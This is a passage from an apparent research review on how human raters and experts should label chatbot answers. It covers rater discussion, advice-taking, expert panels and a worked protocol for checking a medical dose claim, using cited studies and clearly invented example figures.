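Discussion can also expose a misread guideline. Some of the retina specialists had been referring patients for fatty deposits within two "disc diameters" of the centre of vision, although the protocol for those photographs set the limit at one. They corrected this when they conferred. However, the same project used the two-diameter rule for its development photographs, so the correction made the labels consistent but did not show that either rule was better for finding disease.

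Raters can also reach agreement without learning anything. In the pilot meetings for the larger sleep study, discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant technologists or those whom the others thought most expert. In the main study, technologists may also have accepted colleagues' answers because they were tired, especially late in the review. Each had about 860 windows to label and about 380 disputed ones to review, and the team budgeted three hours for both, or under nine seconds per decision, although long stretches of sleep are quick to label.

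A developer who keeps the original labels can partly tell these explanations apart. If raters merely gave in to the majority, the majority's label would survive every discussion. In the eye study, the majority's label changed 113 times, so this kind of conformity can't be the main explanation. One persuasive rater might explain the changes instead. The final grades matched one specialist's original grades with a kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.82 and 0.80 for the other two. These figures are consistent with that specialist being either the best of the three or only the most influential.

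### Sharing numbers and sharing reasons

Questions with known answers offer a better test. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich estimated quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students answered each question five times. On some questions they saw other people's estimates between rounds, but they never spoke. Although they earned money for accuracy and not for agreeing, their estimates converged and their confidence rose, while the group's combined estimate barely improved.

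A piece of arithmetic that the researchers rely on explains how this can happen. If errors are squared, then

error of the average = average error of the individuals − spread of the estimates,

where the spread is the average squared distance from the group's average. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess, then guess again after seeing each other's numbers (the figures are invented).

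| | Guesses | Average individual error | Spread | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60, 80, 130 | 967 | 867 | 100 |
| After | 80, 90, 100 | 167 | 67 | 100 |

The individuals are much more accurate the second time, but the average is still 90. Letting these raters see each other's answers would therefore help a developer who buys one label per item, but not one who averages all three. The second guesses are also more misleading to anyone who treats agreement as a sign of reliability, because the truth now lies at the edge of their range.

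Some of the students also saw a poor summary of the group's opinion, the ordinary mean, which a few wild guesses can inflate. The mean of all the first estimates of Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the answer was 184. The effect of sharing estimates therefore depends partly on how the first guesses are spread. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* offers this as a way to reconcile the conflicting results in this field.

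Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that the Zurich students had needed reasons as well as numbers. They let groups of eight to ten American students discuss each question for 90 seconds in an online chat that also showed everyone's first estimate and confidence. On 12 of the 16 questions, the second estimates were significantly more accurate than the first. Students who answered twice on their own improved on none. But these are gains in individual accuracy, which can rise while the average estimate stays the same, as in the table.

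Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, measured how discussion affects the accuracy of average answers. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people had 20 seconds each to answer questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had a minute to agree on an answer to half of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all the questions again alone. The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. A second attempt without discussion reduced the error by less than 3 per cent, so more time to think does not explain the result.

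Students in a 100-person follow-up experiment said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together. The results fit this account, because the groups did better than they would have by taking the average or median of their members' first guesses or by following the most confident person.

The benefit depended on keeping the groups separate. Estimates within each group became more alike, but the groups moved further from each other, so their errors partly cancelled. The answers from one or two groups were no better than the average of five or ten independent people. For a fixed number of people, drawing each from a different group reduced the error by a further 26 per cent on average. Averaging the private estimates people gave after the discussion was also more accurate overall than averaging the answers their groups had agreed on.

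The formula from the section on fair comparisons helps explain why one group is not enough. Suppose five raters each correlate at 0.45 with an expert and at 0.35 with one another, as in the invented example there. Their average label correlates with the expert at 0.65. If conferring raised the correlation between raters to 0.80, each rater's correlation with the expert would have to rise from 0.45 to 0.60 to keep the average as good. A developer with fifteen raters per item would therefore do better with three separate groups than with one large meeting, and should collect a private label from each rater at the end.

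General-knowledge estimates are unusually well suited to group discussion followed by averaging across groups. People can work out a tower's height from the height of one storey, and one group's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. Errors are less likely to cancel when the labels are categories such as "true" and "false".

### Arguments between crowd workers

Crowd workers have also become more accurate by arguing about text. In MicroTalk, built by Drapeau and colleagues in 2016, workers wrote reasons for their answers and could read another worker's reasons, but could not reply. *Cicero* (2018) replaced this with live conversation. On a task of identifying the relationship a sentence describes, conversation raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the one-shot exchange. On a word-association game, conversation raised accuracy from 66.7 to 98.8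 per cent.

These tasks suit argument because a worker who has found the right answer can usually show why it is right. Other workers can check the decisive phrase that someone points to in a sentence, but they can't check a rater's remark that a news story "sounds like propaganda".

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent work on AI output, is less encouraging. Participants read short debates in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject. In one condition, groups of two to four then discussed the debate for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent after they read the debate, although that gain could be due to chance, and was 62.2 per cent after the discussion. These percentages fit 80 right answers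 out of 127 before the discussion and 79 after it.

Voting without any conversation worked as well as group discussion. A majority vote based on people's judgements after reading the debate was correct 62.5 per cent of the time, or 65.3 per cent when confident people's votes were given more weight. Talking probably added so little because everyone in a group had read the same debate and nobody was an expert, so they had few facts to offer each other.

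Raters who search separately to check a chatbot's answer have more to gain from conferring, because one may have found the regulator's notice while another found only the old leaflet. No published experiment seems to have tested whether comparing sources improves their labels. GlobalLogic's meetings would be a good place to test this, since the company already collects ratings before they begin.

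Developers increasingly use panels of AI models as raters, and these models can conform too. Carro and colleagues gave each model a true or false belief about the subject of a debate, then had panels judge the debate and confer. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Models in the minority changed their answer 54 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for models in the majority. When the panels did not have to agree, 26 per cent of minority models with the right answer gave it up, while 18 per cent of those with the wrong answer corrected it.

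Panels of seven that mixed different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent when they conferred. Copies of one model have little new information to share, so a developer who uses them as raters should probably take a vote instead of having them confer.

### Learning from somebody else's discussion

A discussion between experts may be useful to people who didn't take part in it. Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, tested this with ten eye-care professionals who were not retina specialists. Each looked for four diseases in 36 difficult photographs, then received the correct answers for the ones they had got wrong. Some also read what three specialists had written while resolving their disagreements about those photographs. Everyone then labelled 36 new photographs, each matched to an earlier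 one by what had made the specialists disagree.

Those who read the discussions strongly agreed that they could explain the reasoning to a colleague in 49 per cent of the cases they reviewed, compared with 18 per cent for those who saw only the answers. Those who read the discussions were also more likely to say that they would change how they graded, but they were no more likely to agree with the specialists.

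The raters' labels improved less than their understanding. Accuracy rose from 83 to 93 per cent for retinal artery occlusion, a blockage in one of the eye's arteries, which was significantly more than in the other group. Accuracy did not change for the other three diseases, including diabetic retinopathy. Testing four diseases at the usual threshold gives about a 19 per cent chance of at least one falsely significant result, and only ten people took part, so the result for retinal artery occlusion needs to be replicated.

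The readers' confidence fell more than the other group's, although the researchers had expected it to rise. This may be a benefit, because a rater who has seen three specialists argue over a photograph knows that it is hard to label and is more likely to pass a similar case to an expert.

The participants' comments suggest that they were learning different things. One had missed the scars of earlier laser treatment and resolved to look for them. Others had seen the same narrowed blood vessels as the specialists but used a different threshold for disease. A score that measures agreement with specialists rises whether a rater learns to see more or learns to follow the specialists' convention. Reusing old discussions for training takes little extra work, since the specialists had written theirs only to produce reliable labels. Vague or one-line exchanges helped least.

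### Scoring a consensus against itself

The eye study treated the adjudicated grades as correct and measured everything else against them. The finding that voting missed 11.9 per cent of serious cases therefore means that three specialists changed their minds about those cases after talking. Their reasons make it likely that most of the changes were improvements, but the percentage itself is not evidence of that. The experiment on learning from discussions has the same weakness, because its answer key came from the specialists whose discussions the participants read.

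Si, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CytoCrowd*, criticise this practice and try to avoid it. Four pathologists separately marked abnormal cells and other objects in 446 microscope images, and a senior pathologist then reviewed their marks to produce the reference labels. The four disagreed a great deal, and only 11 per cent of the cells were marked by all four. Where the objects lined up, their majority vote matched the senior pathologist's category 90.3 per cent of the time, more often than five more elaborate ways of combining their labels did. But the reference labels are not fully independent of the four pathologists' marks, because the senior pathologist saw those marks first. The researchers acknowledge that relying on one expert may introduce bias, and suggest using labels verified by biopsy in a future version.

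None of these medical studies checked its consensus against a biopsy, a better scan or the patient's later health. For sleep stages there may be nothing to check against, because the stages are categories that experts apply by eye. For eye disease a check is feasible. Specialists graded 22 photographs as healthy by majority vote, but as moderate disease after discussion. If adjudication was right, those patients should have developed worse disease more often than patients whom everyone had graded as healthy. A quicker but weaker test would be to have specialists who were not in the discussion grade the 22 photographs without knowing either earlier grade.

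### When there is no single answer

Both voting and adjudication assume that an item has one correct label. This is true of a film's release date, but forcing a single label on a sleep window that spans two stages, or a joke that some people find offensive, discards information that a developer may need.

Suppose ten raters judge whether two chatbot replies are rude. All ten call the first rude, and six call the second rude. A majority vote labels both replies rude, so a model trained on those labels can't learn that four of the ten raters didn't find the second one rude. If those four are mostly from one country or generation, the developer also loses the only sign that people in that group would react to the reply differently. Averaging can also hide disagreement, since a reply that half the raters score 1 and half score 5 gets a 3, as does a reply that everyone finds mediocre.

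Adjudication can lose even more information than a vote, because raters who reach agreement through discussion overwrite the record of their disagreement. One of the sleep technologists said that "truly subjective cases" should be recognised as such. In that study, 16 per cent of all windows remained unresolved. A developer who deleted them would test a model only on the easier parts of the night, and one who forced the technologists to agree would penalise the model for uncertainty that the experts shared.

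Keeping the first labels alongside the final ones takes almost no extra work, and it lets a developer train a model to predict that 60 per cent of people will find a reply rude, instead of predicting "rude". Recording why raters still disagree also helps. If they disagree about the right dose because one of them missed the regulator's notice, somebody should correct the mistake, and reporting the disagreement as a range of opinion would be misleading.

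## How can an expert inform a rater without deciding for them?

A good procedure has to limit both over-reliance on expert advice and *under-reliance*, which means ignoring advice when it is right. For example, a rater who asks a cardiologist whether a dose is right might copy the answer, in which case the developer has paid two people for one opinion, or disregard it, in which case the advice had no effect. The experiments with AI explanations described earlier mostly found over-reliance, while psychologists who study advice between people have mostly found under-reliance.

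### How far people move towards advice

In the usual experiment, a person estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise their own. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, were among the early researchers to study such pairs. The standard measure is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

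(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a rater thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a claim is accurate, an expert puts it at 80, and the rater settles on 60. The weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A rater who ignores the expert scores 0, and one who adopts the expert's figure scores 1.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. The true figure may be a little lower, because there were signs that studies showing less use of advice had gone unpublished. People gave advice a weight of 0.48 when the adviser's description suggested high quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor quality.

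Whether 0.48 is too low depends on how good the expert is. If the two people's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate final estimate gives the advice a weight of

E(rater) / (E(rater) + E(expert)),

where E is a person's average squared error. Two equally good people should therefore meet halfway. If the expert's errors are typically half the size of the rater's, their squared errors are in the ratio 1 to 4, and the best weight is 4/5, or 0.8.

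| Weight the rater gives the expert | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the expert) | 4.00 |
| 0.48 (typical for a well-regarded adviser) | 1.31 |
| 0.8 (best) | 0.80 |
| 1 (copies the expert) | 1.00 |

With an expert this good, a rater who gives the expert's advice the typical weight does worse than one who copies it, and even a perfect combination of the two judgments is only slightly better than copying. If a developer wants the most accurate answer to one specialist question and has an expert available for every item, they should use the expert's label. Raters are still useful because experts are scarce. One expert's answer about a drug can help many raters judge many replies, and the raters can assess everything in a reply that doesn't need an expert.

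*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two explanations for why people discount advice: they stay too close to their own first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people quickly form a view of an adviser and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. A rater who notices one mistake by an expert may therefore undervalue that expert's later answers.

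Telling raters how accurate an expert is doesn't ensure that they give the expert's advice the right weight. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers of differing quality. People relied more on the better advisers, but they still gave too much weight to their own judgement, even when told how well they and the adviser had performed. They lost the most accuracy with the best advisers.

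These findings carry over to labelling only in part. In 111 of the 129 samples that Bailey and colleagues combined, people received advice through a computer, usually as only a number. Bailey and colleagues also left out choices between categories, the form most labels take. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, proposed a model that includes the interaction between adviser and advised, but Bailey and colleagues say that researchers have relatively neglected this interaction. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, found a similar gap across 143 studies, in which the experiments took place in laboratories and the research inside organisations was observational.

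The contrast with the AI experiments may come from what people saw and when. In the advice experiments, people committed to an estimate and then saw a number with no explanation. In the AI experiments, they read a fluent argument for a verdict, often before forming a view. A developer can control what raters see and when they see it.

### Rating before contact

If the rater records a label before any contact with the expert, the developer can see what the expert changed, and the rater's own judgement may be better protected. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accepted a simulated AI's suggestions about food. One required people to decide before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing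 the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but did not eliminate it. People tended to like the most effective designs least.

There is some evidence that trained raters can resist suggestions they see first. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019), medical and teaching specialists marked the reasoning steps in students' diagnoses. Some saw a model's suggested labels, while others worked without them. The suggestions made the work faster, and the researchers found no noteworthy bias. But only nine specialists took part, and they were told to accept a suggestion only if they would have chosen it anyway. Schulz and colleagues also cite an earlier study of grammatical labels in which suggestions did bias the raters. A generalist who is unsure about cardiology would probably find a cardiologist's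 suggestions harder to resist.

The main argument against rating first is that people defend the opinions they have formed. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011) asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group gave an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. The other group wasn't told what the food was and had to answer using only six other people's estimates. Their answers were off by 66 calories on average, compared with 76 for the first group, who kept their initial estimate 52.5 per cent of the time.

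In a second experiment, nobody gave a first estimate, but the students who knew the food still missed by 76 calories and those who didn't by 66. This suggests that recording the estimate was not what hurt accuracy. People who can see the item form an opinion whether or not anyone asks for it, so asking probably does little harm.

The plain average of the six estimates missed by about 55 calories, which was closer than either group's answers. If a developer only needs to combine several opinions, a computer should do it. The rater's time is better spent on problems that averaging can't detect, such as an expert's answer that applies to a different patient.

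### Asking the expert a question

If raters discount advice partly because they can't see the reasons for it, an expert should explain those reasons. If raters also adopt verdicts too readily, the expert should withhold the verdict. The expert could do both by answering a factual question and leaving the rater to work out the label. In the closest test in AI labelling, the DeepMind experiment, quotations helped raters, while adding the system's verdicts caused harm. However, the help came from an AI system rather than a person.

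The answers to some factual questions decide the label. If the rater asks a cardiologist "Is 20 mg the right starting dose for a 78-year-old?" and the cardiologist replies "No", the cardiologist has supplied the label. The rater could instead ask "What starting dose would you give, and what does it depend on?" This leaves the rater something to judge and lets the cardiologist mention kidney function, which the rater would not have known to ask about.

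An experiment in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) gives a reason for caution. The researchers worked with two education experts on written guidelines for labelling what tutors do in maths lessons. They tried three ways of using the experts to improve the guidelines, which six language models applied. In the first, the experts edited revisions that a model had proposed. In the second, they answered a model's questions about how to tell similar labels apart, without seeing the transcripts. In the third, they labelled difficult passages and explained their choices. In the second and third, a model then rewrote the guidelines using the experts' answers or explanations.

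| Guidelines | Share of labels matching the experts' |
|---|---|
| Original version | 53.4% |
| Experts edited a model's revisions (best result) | 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions (best result) | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled passages and gave reasons | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | 57.8% |

Answering questions helped, but labelling real passages with reasons helped more, for about the same three hours of each expert's time. The experts also rated the questions as the most demanding of the three tasks, probably in part because explaining a judgement about a case is easier than stating a general rule. This suggests that an expert should work on the actual case, give reasons, and record a verdict that the developer can use even if the rater never sees it. But the result comes from only two experts on one project, who had also made the reference labels. It also concerns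 instructions for models, so it doesn't show that a human rater should see an expert's verdict.

### What to hide from the expert

An expert who knows that the rater thinks a reply is accurate may look for reasons to agree, and one who knows that a respected model wrote it may check less carefully. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate a new test by comparing its results with a panel of doctors' decisions about who has the disease. If the doctors see the test's results, they may rely on them, and the test will then appear more accurate than it is.

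In *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues reviewed 318 studies that used such panels. In 18 per cent, the panel saw the result of the test under evaluation. The reviewers acknowledge that hiding the result can deprive the panel of useful information, but they generally recommend hiding it because it is hard to predict whether hiding or showing it will do more harm.

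For a chatbot's reply, this means hiding the model's name and the rater's label from the expert. The expert can also answer the factual question before seeing the reply. If a cardiologist has already written "10 mg, or 5 mg with weak kidneys", the chatbot's 20 mg can't have influenced that answer. The expert should still read the reply afterwards, because it may contain a second mistake that nobody asked about. No study reviewed here measured how much either precaution changes experts' answers about chatbots.

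### Several experts, writing separately

One expert may not have read the latest notice. Two or three give some protection, provided that the first to speak doesn't sway the others. Among the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed, the commonest panel size was three. The panels reached their decisions in these ways:

| How the panel worked | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Experts judged separately, and a rule such as a majority vote combined their answers | 33% |
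| Experts discussed every case from the start | 27% |
| Experts judged separately, then discussed disagreements | 11% |
| Experts judged separately, and another expert settled disagreements | 8% |
| Unclear or not reported | 21% |

At least 52 per cent of the studies began with separate judgements, as did about two-thirds of those that described their method. These figures show only what researchers do. Kellerhuis and colleagues note that researchers know little about which design works best, or even how the number of experts affects accuracy.

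The *Delphi method* is the best-known way to let experts learn from each other without meeting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s for forecasting. Each expert answers alone. A coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with reasons, and asks them to reconsider. After a few rounds, the coordinator usually reports the median and the remaining spread. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to dominate, but people can still drift towards the middle, as the Zurich students did when they saw one another's estimates. The reasons therefore matter more than the summary figures.

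In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tested a similar procedure on 1,100 chest X-rays. Two separate panels of three radiologists examined each image for six problems. Each radiologist first judged alone. If a panel's members disagreed, they took turns, in random order, to label the image again and leave anonymous written comments. After two rounds, a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements.

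The researchers had no independent proof of what was wrong with each patient, so they measured how closely the two panels agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Finding | One radiologist per panel | Majority of three | Positive if any of the three saw it | After written rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patches in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
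| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule (small lump) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

No method was best for every finding, which makes sense because radiologists disagree about different findings for different reasons. They disagree about fractures because some miss a thin crack. Once one radiologist points it out, the others generally accept it, so trusting whoever saw it works as well as a discussion. For fluid in the lungs, they see the same haze but differ on how much of it counts as fluid. Written comments helped with that, though a clearer definition might help more. Nodules remained difficult because one panel was more willing to answer "possibly", and the researchers suggest that another kind of scan may be necessary.

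Disagreements about a chatbot's claims probably divide in the same way. Some arise because an expert missed a source, and others because the developer has not defined "inaccurate" clearly. The panels can also agree and still be wrong, since both can overlook the same crack.

The written rounds resolved 88 per cent of the disagreements within two turns, and the radiologists never had to find a time when all three were free. A cardiologist could likewise answer a rater's question between appointments.

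Some disagreements will remain after any number of rounds, so the procedure needs a way to end. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) used one for photographs from Thailand's national eye-screening programme. Two retina specialists graded each selected photograph separately, then took turns revising their grades, each seeing the other's grade and comments. If they still disagreed after each had graded the photograph three times, a separate senior specialist set the reference label independently. A developer who uses this method should also record when the first two specialists never agreed.

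### Which items to send

Experts can't see everything, so a developer needs a rule for choosing items. Disagreement is the most practical signal. He and colleagues measured it among their models with

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n,

where n is the number of models and p is the share of them that chose a given label, summed over all the labels chosen. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. When six models split five to one, D is 0.25, and when they split three to three it is 0.39. If the only labels are "accurate" and "inaccurate", 0.39 is the highest score possible, so a developer who sent experts only items above 0.5 would never send any.

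Disagreement between models did identify hard cases. On 825 passages that the experts had already labelled, three models' majority vote was less accurate where the models disagreed more. The improved guidelines also helped most with the labels that models disagreed about most. But He and colleagues did not give the experts a random set of passages for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much targeting disagreement contributed.

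Experts who review only disagreements miss the mistakes that everyone shares. In the Thai study, specialists reviewed every photograph on which the local grader and the AI system disagreed, if at least one of them had reported moderate disease or worse, and a random 5 per cent of the photographs on which the two agreed. The researchers first treated every other agreed grade as correct, and calculated that local graders caught 73 per cent of the diseased eyes and the AI system caught 97 per cent. When they used the random sample to estimate how often both had been wrong together, those figures fell to 61 and 86 per cent. The specialists had upheld about 96 per cent of the agreed grades in the sample, but diseased eyes were uncommon, so a small number of shared misses made a large difference.

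Low confidence is a reasonable second signal if the developer has checked that it predicts mistakes, as it did for the DeepMind fact-checking system. It is less reliable for people, since raters in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues remained fairly confident in many cases where they had missed an error.

The third consideration is the harm a wrong label could do. Consulting an expert is worthwhile if

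chance that the label is wrong × chance that the expert corrects it × cost of the error

exceeds the expert's fee. Say the fee is $30 (all these figures are invented). A film date with a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, a 90 per cent chance of correction and an error cost of $5 is worth $1.35 of expert attention. A drug dose with only a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, a 70 per cent chance of correction and an error cost of $5,000 is worth $105. Nobody knows such costs precisely, but the comparison explains why a dose should go to an expert even when every rater is confident.

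Under a workable rule, an item would go to an expert if raters disagree, if their confidence is low, or if it belongs to a listed category such as drug doses. A random 5 per cent of all other items would go too. If experts saw 15 per cent of items in total, the $30 fee would add an average of $4.50 per item.

### A protocol for one medical claim

The earlier example of the invented heart drug shows how these choices fit together. A 78-year-old asks the chatbot for the usual starting dose, and it replies "20 mg once a day", citing the 2016 leaflet.

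1. The rater reads the reply and records a label, a probability and a reason before looking anything up.
2. The rater searches, saves the sources and labels the reply again.
3. The software flags the item for an expert because the reply gives a dose.
4. The rater writes a factual question that doesn't reveal their own view or the chatbot's answer. The software adds two fixed questions: "What else would you need to know about this person?" and "What is your source, and what is its date?"
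5. Two experts answer separately. They see the user's question and the rater's, but not the reply, the rater's label or the model's name.
6. If their answers differ, each reads the other's anonymously and may revise, up to twice. The software passes any remaining difference to the rater.
7. The rater reads the answers and sources, then gives a final label and a reason.
8. The experts read the reply and record their own verdicts, which the rater doesn't see. If they disagree with each other or with the rater, a senior expert sets the reference label independently.

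The first fixed question may reveal the missing kidney test. The second guards against an expert who relies on memory and hasn't heard of the 2023 notice. The last step catches mistakes that the rater's question didn't cover, and lets the developer see whether raters draw the right conclusions from what experts tell them.

The stored record might look like this:

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| First label | Accurate, 80% sure. "Precise and has a citation." |
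| After searching | Accurate, 90% sure. Source: 2016 hospital leaflet |
| Reason for sending | Drug dose |
| Rater's question | "What starting dose would you give, and what does it depend on?" |
| First expert | 10 mg over the age of 75, but 5 mg with weak kidneys. Test first. Source: regulator's notice, 2023 |
| Second expert | 10 mg. Source: same notice |
| After one exchange | Second expert agrees: "I had assumed a normal kidney test." |
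| Final label | Inaccurate, 95% sure. "Old dose, and no mention of a kidney test." |
| Experts' hidden verdicts | Inaccurate; inaccurate |
| Date of label | 1 December 2026 |

A developer who kept only the final label would not learn that searching made the rater more confident in a wrong answer, which is the most useful finding. The record also keeps the first label, so the developer can study how misleading the reply is.

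Free-text reasons are hard to analyse in bulk. *Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) turned the official manual for scoring sleep into 36 rules with 52 conditions. A technologist picked the rule behind a decision and marked each of its conditions "no", "unlikely", "likely" or "yes", with room for comments. In a trial, agreement rose over three rounds from about 63 to 86 per cent for panels using this form, and from about 66 to 83 per cent for panels using free text. The two groups scored different kinds of patient, so the form may not explain the difference. For the heart drug, a rule might read "Start on 10 mg if the patient is over 75 and has normal kidneys". The rater could easily mark the first condition "yes" but would find nothing in the conversation to settle the second, so the form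 would need an "unknown" option, which the sleep version lacked.

Other raters could reuse the experts' answers whenever a chatbot mentions the same drug, which would spread the cost. As with shared links, one mistake would affect many labels. Each stored answer therefore needs a review date, and the software should send some repeat questions to new experts.

### What has been tested on AI labels

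Most of the protocol's parts have some evidence behind them, but much of it comes from other work.

| Part of the protocol | Tested in AI labelling | Carried over |
|---|---|---|
| First label before advice | Partly: specialists who saw a model's suggestions first showed no clear bias | Experiments on calorie estimates and AI advice about food |
| Facts without a verdict | Yes, when an AI system supplied the evidence | Explanations of why people discount advice |
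| Experts blind to the label and the model | No direct test | Recommendations for medical panels |
| Anonymous written rounds | Yes, for medical images | The Delphi method |
| Sending disagreements to experts | Partly: models did the labelling, with no random comparison | Not applicable |
| Random checks of agreed items | Yes, for eye photographs | Not applicable |
| Keeping every label and reason | Shown to be practicable for sleep recordings | Not applicable |

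Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on chatbot answers, or to have compared an expert's factual answer with the same expert's verdict.

### A test with some wrong advice

A developer could run that comparison on claims whose truth is already settled. Each rater labels a claim, then receives a correct expert answer, a wrong one or none, and labels it again. The developer chooses at random which of these the rater gets, and whether the answer comes as facts with a source or as a verdict. The wrong answers should be believable, ideally real mistakes that experts have made, such as quoting the 20 mg dose from the old leaflet.

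The table gives invented results for one format, with 200 ratings in each column.

| | No answer | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first, right at the end | 114 | 118 | 78 |
| Right at first, wrong at the end | 6 | 2 | 42 |
| Wrong at first, right at the end | 8 | 56 | 4 |
| Wrong at first, wrong at the end | 72 | 24 | 76 |
| Right at the end | 61% | 87% | 41% |

Of the 120 raters who were right at first and then received a wrong answer, 42 switched, an over-reliance rate of 35 per cent. Five per cent of raters who were right at first switched without any advice, so the wrong answer accounts for about 30 percentage points of that rate. Of the 80 raters who were wrong at first and then received a correct answer, 24 stayed wrong, an under-reliance rate of 30 per cent.

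A developer can use the same figures to decide whether to involve the rater at all. If experts are right a fraction q of the time, advised raters will be right 0.87q + 0.41(1 − q) of the time. They beat raters without advice when q is above about 0.43, but they beat the experts themselves only when q is below about 0.76. If experts are right 90 per cent of the time, advised raters would be right 82 per cent of the time, and the developer would do better to use the experts' answers. For raters to improve on a good expert, facts with a source would have to help them more than advice does.

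The researchers should also choose the share of wrong answers carefully. If a third of the advice is wrong, raters may notice and stop trusting any of it, as the findings on reputation suggest, and the test will understate over-reliance. If one answer in ten were wrong, the experiment would be closer to real work, but it would take 2,000 ratings with advice to collect 200 with wrong advice. The researchers should tell raters afterwards which answers were wrong, and keep all the labels from the test out of the training data.
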